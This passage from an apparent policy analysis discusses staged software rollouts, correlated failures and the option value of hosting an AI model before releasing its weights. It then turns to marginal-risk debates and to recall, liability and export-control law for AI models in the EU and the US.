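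Better monitoring can shorten the delay without missing more faults. If engineers check an ordinary statistical test repeatedly and stop at the first significant result, they get too many false alarms. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) describes a method used at Netflix that allows continuous checking while controlling the false-alarm rate, so the company can stop a bad release as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

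Faults in AI models may be harder to catch this way. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) considers models that a company updates because the data they handle have changed. The data may keep changing during the canary test, which makes the old and new versions harder to compare. The same change may have corrupted the data used to train the new version. Both problems lower d. Judging a chatbot by whether users like its answers also lowers d.

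### Repairs by hand and the choice of when to patch

In the formula, L is the same for every broken machine, but repairing machines by hand creates a queue. Suppose 100 technicians each need 15 minutes per machine. They can repair 400 machines in an hour, with an average wait of about half an hour. If 40,000 machines break, the last repair is finished after 100 hours and the average wait is about 50 hours. A hundred times as many broken machines therefore cause about 10,000 times as much downtime, so the formula understates the value of staging.

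If the supplier can undo the fault remotely, L may be very small. If L is $5 per machine, the break-even delay for the ordinary update falls from 13.5 hours to about seven minutes. A reliable way to restore broken machines can therefore partly replace staging, although the CrowdStrike fault disabled the connection that a remote repair would have needed.

The formula also treats h as constant, but h may rise during the delay because sending a security patch to a canary group lets attackers study it while most machines are still vulnerable. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that AI will let attackers turn a newly published patch into an attack very quickly. It also advises organisations to work out which of their patch checks are essential and which remain only because of bureaucratic inertia.

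Good data on h are scarce. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) found 59 flaws for which the first recorded fix came a median of 7.6 days after the first recorded attack. But for 50 of them, the recorded attack date was the day a catalogue listed the flaw as exploited, so the real attacks may have started much earlier.

System administrators have long faced a similar choice. *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime* (Beattie, Arnold and colleagues, 2002) advised them to install a patch once the expected cost of a break-in exceeded the expected cost of a bad patch plus the work of installing it. The chance of a break-in rises as attack tools spread, while the chance of an undiscovered fault in the patch falls as other people try it.

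Beattie and colleagues examined 112 security patches and found that suppliers had revised or withdrawn 20 of them, or 18%. This share is far higher than one in 4,000 because it includes minor faults, for which L would be much smaller. Half of the problems came to light within about 17 days. Beattie and colleagues suggested waiting 10 or 30 days before installing a patch, because the discovery of faults slowed at those points. Those waits look too long now that attacks can begin within a day of a patch's release.

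They conceded in a footnote that delay would work much less well if everyone followed their advice. Administrators who wait learn from those who patch early, so they would learn nothing if everyone waited. A supplier that chooses a canary group solves this problem by ensuring that someone receives the patch first.

### Many small failures or one large one

Two groups of machines can have the same average failure rate but differ greatly in how many fail at once. For example, 1,000 hospitals might each lose their records system on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about ten systems are down on a typical day, and the chance that 30 or more are down on a given day is less than one in a million. If all the failures come from one shared fault, all 1,000 systems are down on one day in 100 and none are down on the other days.

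Both cases average ten hospitals down a day. If each failure did the same harm, the average harm would also be equal. But patients can go to a neighbouring hospital when only ten are down, which they can't do when all of them are. If harm rises with the square of the number of hospitals down, the shared fault does about 91 times as much harm on average.

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that reliance on one operating system, Microsoft Windows, had become a danger to society. It cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002. Computer worms such as Nimda and Slammer could spread widely because nearly all the machines had the same flaws.

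Geer and colleagues distinguished redundancy from diversity. A spare computer protects against a random breakdown, but not against an attack that can disable both machines. They proposed that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in government or any critical industry.

In the hospital example, splitting the hospitals equally between two unrelated systems would reduce the chance of a complete failure from one in 100 to one in 10,000. It would also roughly double the number of days on which something goes wrong, because either system could fail. If harm rises with the square of the number of hospitals down, the average harm would fall by about half.

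The report was controversial partly because its publisher, a trade association, had campaigned against Microsoft's monopoly. Geer lost his job as chief technology officer of the consulting company @Stake after co-writing it, according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). *Monoculture on the Potomac* (2003) agreed that reliance on Microsoft was a security risk but found the report "strangely unsatisfactory".

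In *Monoculture*, a published exchange with Geer, Dave Aucsmith objected that diversity costs money. An organisation has to buy, run and maintain each system, and may have to write its own programs more than once. He pointed out that airlines save money by standardising on a few types of aircraft, although a design defect could ground the whole fleet. The Airbus A320 directive of November 2025 illustrates both the risk and the benefit of standardising, since one fault affected thousands of aircraft but airlines fixed nearly all of them within days.

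Microsoft later adopted a cheaper form of diversity, announcing in March 2006 that Windows Vista would scramble its code to hinder viruses and worms. Geer claimed "total vindication", though he thought the underlying risk had not changed. Scrambling can make one attack less likely to work on every machine, but it would probably do little against a faulty update, which gives every machine the same wrong instructions.

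The CrowdStrike outage supports the general argument more than it supports the proposed cap. Mac and Linux computers kept working, so organisations with a mix of systems had something to fall back on. But fewer than 1% of Windows machines crashed, and a product with far less than a 50% market share can still be used by many hospitals and airlines. A regulator worried about correlated failure would therefore have to look at which organisations use a product as well as how many computers run it.

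Correlated failure is also a concern for AI models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* suggests that released weights could reduce it because users can adapt them in different ways. That would help with faults that adaptation changes, but not with a defect that every derivative inherits from the original.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Because released weights cannot be recalled, hosting a model first keeps open the choice of whether to release its weights. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974) developed a way to value this flexibility in environmental decisions, such as whether to build on wild land when nobody yet knows how much future generations will value it.

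The OECD defines *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain and waiting offers a chance to learn more.

In this two-period example, a maker chooses between hosting an AI model and releasing its weights. There is a 20% chance that the model has a dangerous ability, which becomes apparent only at the end of the first period. The numbers below are invented and represent net benefit to society.

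| Plan | First period | Second period if safe (80%) | Second period if dangerous (20%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | 10 | −40 | 10 |
| Host in both periods | 4 | 4 | 0 | 7.2 |
| Host, then release if safe | 4 | 10 | 0 | 12 |

A maker that compared only immediate release with permanent hosting would choose release, because release is worth 10 and permanent hosting is worth 7.2. If the maker can host now and still release later, hosting is worth 12. The increase of 4.8 is the quasi-option value, and in this example it makes hosting the better choice.

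Waiting gives up a benefit of 6 in the first period and avoids an expected harm of 0.2 × 40, or 8. If the hosted trial might miss the danger, the harm avoided has to be multiplied by the chance of detecting it. Waiting is better when:

Chance of danger × chance of detecting it × harm > benefit lost by waiting

The condition for a staged rollout also applies here, with the hosted trial in place of the canary group. In this case, the trial must detect at least 75% of dangers to justify the wait. That may be difficult because users of a hosted model cannot alter its weights, so they will not discover what an altered version can do. The maker would have to test modified versions itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

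*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends this order of release, starting with hosted access for a few customers. Trials vary greatly in length. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 264 days after announcing it, while Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 after eleven days. Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss had no such interval. Eleven days may be enough to find an obvious fault, but probably not one that users take months to discover.

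Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that some conclusions about option value change when partial steps are possible. A maker could take a partial step by releasing a smaller model first and learning from how people modify it while keeping the larger one on its servers.

### When similar weights are already public

The two-period example assumes that the danger depends on this maker's decision. If other companies have already published equally capable weights, an attacker can use those instead. *Marginal risk* is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with other models or older tools such as web search.

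*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, a paper led by Kapoor and Bommasani, sets out six steps for assessing the risk of misuse. An analyst identifies the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties. Of seven earlier studies of misuse, only one covered the steps adequately.

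Using this method in early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for finding software flaws, partly because attackers already had automated tools. They judged it to be considerable for sexual images of real people, because released image generators had made these much easier to produce. The judgement about software flaws is now out of date, since models with released weights can write working attacks on real software.

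How much harm a release adds depends largely on how soon a substitute would appear. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced models with released weights several months behind the best closed ones. Commey cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate of a gap of four to seven months for cybersecurity. If a released model would cause harm at a steady rate for five years, but equivalent weights would appear six months later anyway, releasing it would add about a tenth of the total harm. In the two-period example, the expected harm avoided by waiting would fall from 8 to 0.8, below the lost benefit of 6, so the maker should release now.

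But the same reasoning applies to the benefits. If equivalent weights are already public, hospitals and researchers can use those too. Suppose those weights already provide 90% of both the benefit and the harm of release. Waiting then avoids a harm of 0.8 and gives up a benefit of 0.6, so it is still slightly better. Marginal risk is a good argument for release only if existing models already provide a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. If the shares are equal, release adds little harm or benefit.

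Critics also object to the choice of baseline, because small increases in risk can add up. Wallace and colleagues recognised this with gpt-oss, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls it a "boiling frog" scenario. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* asks developers to state whether they compare a new model with the riskiest model already available or with a world without modern AI.

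In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to competitors' models when judging marginal risk. They argue that matching a competitor's weaker safeguards leaves total risk unchanged only if the risk does not grow with the number of users and the two models are no more dangerous together than either is alone. A company would also need to know how capable its rival's model is and how well that model's safeguards work, which is hard to establish even for its own model.

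*Marginal risk is BS* uses a cruder calculation. With only three to ten leading developers, each one's equal share of the total risk would be between a tenth and a third. If the total is catastrophic, even a tenth is too much. In the two-period example, raising the harm from 40 to 400 would justify waiting even if release added only a tenth of that harm.

A comparison made at release can also miss later changes in how dangerous a model is. Tse and colleagues suggest reassessing the model when this happens, although by then it would be too late to stop the release.

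### Which assumptions change the answer

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not weigh the benefits of release against the risk or account for the downsides of withholding a model. The benefits of release include local control, repeatable experiments, adapting a model to a neglected language, more competition, and less power for a few companies to decide what a model may do.

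In the two-period example, all of these belong in the benefit of 6 that waiting gives up. Changing one assumption at a time shows how easily the answer can flip:

| Assumption | Harm avoided by waiting | Benefit lost by waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 | 6 | Wait |
| Chance of danger is 10% | 4 | 6 | Release |
| Trial detects only half of dangers | 4 | 6 | Release |
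| Release brings 50% more extra benefit | 8 | 9 | Release |
| Public weights replace 90% of the harm only | 0.8 | 6 | Release |
| Public weights replace 90% of harm and benefit | 0.8 | 0.6 | Wait, narrowly |
| Harm is ten times greater | 80 | 6 | Wait |

A fuller model by Commey distinguishes between the groups that would gain access. Well-funded attackers may steal a model, copy its abilities or use a foreign substitute, while small organisations trying to defend themselves may have no alternative. If a group obtains substitutes at a rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt). Other things being equal, release therefore helps groups with a lower λ more.

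In Commey's illustrative example, sophisticated attackers obtain a substitute for the model at a rate of 0.95 per year, and defenders at 0.70. After one year, 39% of these attackers and 50% of defenders would still lack a substitute, so release would give a larger share of defenders a new capability. But it would also help casual attackers, who have few other ways to get such a model, and defenders gain protection only after they have used the model to find and fix flaws.

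Commey's model compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Releasing weights with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, giving selected defenders early access before release in 31.3%, permanent hosting in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. Commey chose the ranges for the assumptions to illustrate competing effects rather than estimating them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. Widening the ranges raised the share for permanent hosting to 32.3%, and narrowing them lowered it to 7.7%.

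The assumptions about casual misuse and the benefits of release had especially large effects. Permanent hosting was best in 2.5% of the combinations with the least casual misuse and 38.2% of those with the most. Its share fell from 31.5% where the extra benefits of release were smallest to 6.5% where they were largest. It also fell, from 25.8% to 12.7%, with higher assumed losses from failures of the hosted system itself, such as a security breach or an outage that affects every user at once.

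## What the law can order for products, software and AI models

A safety recall in the United States requires the carmaker to notify owners and to repair the car, replace it or refund its price. The carmaker generally has to do this at no charge, though the no-charge requirement does not apply to cars first sold more than 15 years before the recall notice. Federal law does not require private owners to have the repair done, as GAO points out. They can also legally sell the car unrepaired, because the ban on selling unrepaired recalled cars covers only new ones.

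An order to correct a product can therefore achieve only what the people it binds are able to do. A carmaker can at least offer a repair to every owner it finds. Orders under the newer law on AI models mostly bind the developer, who might not control the copies.

### Recalling a model under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act borrows the terms "recall" and "withdrawal" from product safety law. Under the amended definitions, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3*, a recall is "any measure aiming to achieve" the return to the provider, removal from service or disabling of an AI system that deployers already have. A withdrawal is any measure aiming to keep a system still in the supply chain off the market.

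Both definitions concern AI *systems*, meaning complete products such as a chatbot. The Act treats the *general-purpose AI model* inside the chatbot separately and does not define what recalling one would mean. Yet the power set out in the European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission would probably apply the definitions for systems by analogy. On that reading, its requests might require the following:

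| Request | Hosted model | Released weights | Beyond the maker's reach once weights are out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the risk | Add a filter or change the model | Publish a corrected version | Holders who keep the old version |
| Restrict supply | Block users in the EU or serve only approved customers | Limit downloads from the maker's own pages | Other download sites and torrents |
| Withdraw | Stop serving the model in the EU | Delete the files and ask other sites to do the same | Sites that refuse |
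| Recall | Stop serving the model, since users have no copy | Ask holders to delete their copies | Private copies |

The provider of a hosted model could comply with most of these requests quickly. Blocking users by region is easier than blocking them by nationality, which Anthropic could not do in June 2026. Some users would disguise their location to avoid a regional block.

Whether the maker of released weights could comply depends on the word "aiming". If a sincere attempt is enough, the maker could comply by deleting its own pages, notifying other sites and warning users, even if thousands of copies survived. If the copies must stop working, no maker could comply. The first reading seems more likely, because the Commission may request only measures that are "necessary and appropriate". The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes,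 so the definition of a recall, read literally, does not cover the copy on a hobbyist's laptop.

The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to make these requests has been enforceable since 2 August 2026 and applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

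But Article 93 applies to providers, and most people who copy or alter a model are not its provider. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines generally treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and few fine-tuned models come close to that threshold. The Commission might reach download sites through the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but it would have to show that the weights were illegal content.

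A recall request would also come late in the process. The AI Office, which supervises these models, calls informal compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, 2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) likewise describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as measures for serious cases. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments that address the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Delay matters more for released weights than for a hosted model, because people can keep copying the weights during the talks, while the provider of a hosted model can still change it afterward.

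The Act exempts open-source models from some transparency duties only if they do not pose systemic risk, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Training Llama 3.1 405B took nearly four times that many. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned that this threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years, although they had written the chapter with only five to 15 companies in mind.

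Companies that sign the code agree to complete a full assessment of systemic risks before placing a model on the market, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. For models whose weights will be released, the Act can probably achieve the most before release, while the maker still has the only copies.

The rules for complete AI systems are taking effect more slowly. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will have to correct, withdraw, disable or recall any that break the rules. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The amendments that postponed these rules also ban AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent,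 or of children, from 2 December 2026. The ban could cover an application built on an old image generator, but it is less clear whether it covers the weights alone.

### Liability and the duty to supply updates

Two other EU laws cover software more generally. The new Product Liability Directive governs who pays when a defective product hurts someone, and the Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to fix security flaws. The dates below for both laws come from the texts adopted in 2024.

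| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI models |
| 11 September 2026 | Cyber Resilience Act: duty to report flaws that attackers are using |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive, for products marketed from then on |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for most high-risk systems |
| 11 December 2027 | Cyber Resilience Act: remaining duties, including security updates |
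| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the user's machine or in the cloud. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. The damage can be death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), or the loss of private property or data. Businesses cannot use the directive to recover their own losses. If the directive had applied to the CrowdStrike outage, a patient injured because a hospital's computers failed might have had a claim, but Delta would not have.

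A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product is within the maker's control. A maker that can supply updates counts as having control. The directive does not order anyone to supply updates, but a maker that neglects them may have to pay damages. According to its preamble, a maker should not be liable if it supplied the update and the owner failed to install it.

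This treatment of updates fits hosted models well because the provider can always change them, but it is less clear how it applies to released weights. A maker that learned of a danger and published corrected weights could argue that it had done its part and that holders had chosen to keep the old version. It might still be liable for a defect present from the start, such as a dangerous ability learned in training.

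The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, including remote processing that the product needs in order to work. Makers will have to handle security flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, and generally supply security updates free. Where suitable, these updates must install automatically unless the user opts out. This should help with devices like the printers that stayed vulnerable to Heartbleed because no update existed, at least while their makers are in business. The Act does not require makers to release updates in stages, so a maker could comply and still send out a faulty update all at once, as CrowdStrike did.

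Both laws exempt free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a program is therefore not liable under the directive if it fails, but a company that builds the program into a product it sells is liable for the whole product. The Cyber Resilience Act also places lighter duties, without fines, on foundations and similar organisations that support open-source software intended for commercial use.

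Released weights do not qualify for the exemption merely because they are free to download. A company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid services may well be acting commercially, and some popular models may not count as open source because their licences restrict how they can be used. The Cyber Resilience Act defines "software" as computer code, and it is debatable whether a file of numbers fits that definition. Even if the Act covers weights, it deals with security flaws, so it would not require a maker to correct a model merely because it gives dangerous medical advice.

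### The legal route of the June 2026 order

The US government, which had no equivalent of Article 93, used export law when it wanted Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 restricted in June 2026. The Commerce Department can privately inform a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security, a law and policy site, describes these letters as a fairly regular tool for controlling sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

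The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

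The weakest point is the assumption that using a hosted model involves an export. US rules treat the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, and never receives the weights. Commerce advised in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it lacked that power.

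Commerce could reply that users can extract some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules on deemed exports do not cover finished programs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from them. If sharing a finished program does not count as releasing its source code, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers count as releasing the model.

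The order was also much broader than the second ground, because the regulation on military intelligence names particular countries and the letter covered foreigners from all countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual reason for concern, but calls a worldwide requirement on this basis unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

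An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The department withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never decide whether it was lawful. The episode still shows that even an order of doubtful legality can make a provider switch off a hosted model within hours, because the provider is a known company with a lot to lose by disobeying.

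### Whether this amounts to licensing

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the government to review advanced models and expressly disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing". In *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, Conner (2026) nevertheless calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The government has not published the system's rules, and Conner asks which models it covers and who may see the rules.

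Conner had set out the full argument in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Conner argues that no single step creates a licensing system, but that the steps together do. Commerce forced Anthropic to withdraw its models. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. A company that has watched a rival lose its main product may not feel free to refuse such a request. The Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, had reached much the same conclusion in June, in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

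The description fits what happened that summer, though it rests on only two companies. A real licensing law, by contrast, would set out what a company must prove, how long the government has to decide and how to appeal. Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, and proposes that Congress grant a temporary power to do so, with public disclosure and court review.

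### Export rules and published weights

US export rules are much more lenient towards weights that anyone can download, because they generally exclude technology and software that the owner has *published*, meaning made available to the public without restricting further distribution. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule exempted published weights because the export-control bureau judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it.

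Export law is therefore least effective for the models that are hardest to correct. On 13 June 2026, the day after the order to Anthropic, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which any business can download and run on its own hardware, according to Lawfare. A letter from the Commerce Department could not have switched off downloaded copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

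Regulators could most easily control model weights before publication, when a US developer still has the only copies. But requiring developers to get permission before publishing might violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech. Courts might treat weights differently, because programmers read source code to exchange ideas, whereas nobody can read billions of weights. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) considers the question open and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only limited room to regulate open-weight models.

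### The dispute over banning released weights

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) that the government should review released weights as it reviews hosted models, and ban any weights that fail. He reports that the voluntary framework apparently leaves out released weights. A ban could cover sites such as Hugging Face and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It would also deter ordinary companies, which do not want to build products on something illegal. MacCarthy compares the ban to gun control and to laws against child sexual abuse material, which governments enforce even though some people break them.

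The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, replies that a ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad "would simply download them". An article in Just Security adds that export controls on open models would defeat the purpose of open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends abandoning export controls that fail to achieve their aims, but agrees with MacCarthy that companies providing access to models are often well placed to act.

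Past removals of model weights left copies on torrents and private disks, and smaller models run on a personal computer. MacCarthy therefore goes too far in suggesting that people would have to get banned weights from a major platform or run them on a large cloud service. The comparison with guns is also imperfect, because confiscating a gun takes it out of use, while deleting a file leaves every other copy intact. The comparison with illegal images is closer. Laws against such images have not eliminated them, but they give hosting companies a strong reason to look for and remove them.

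As with removals by companies, Peng's objection is stronger for a capable group than for casual users. A ban would also take the model away from people using it for legitimate work, including security teams like the one at Hugging Face that relied on GLM-5.2 in July. The value of a ban therefore depends on how much of the harm comes from people it would deter and how easily legitimate users could switch to a safer model.

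Neither question can be answered from legal texts. A law can require a US cloud company to stop running a model, but its text does not show how many of the company's customers would then move to a foreign host, or whether an attacker already has a copy. No government appears to have banned a widely used set of weights and measured the result. The closest evidence comes from cases where companies removed weights themselves, but those removals had no legal force and rarely covered more than one site.

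MacCarthy concedes that US law cannot easily reach foreign hosts, and so proposes cooperating with China on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, noting that the two countries' police already work together against child abuse networks and online scams. The United States could also require every model sold or used there to meet its safety rules, which would give foreign developers a reason to comply before they publish. This incentive would work best on companies that want American customers, and would have little effect on other developers or on anyone who already has the model's weights.
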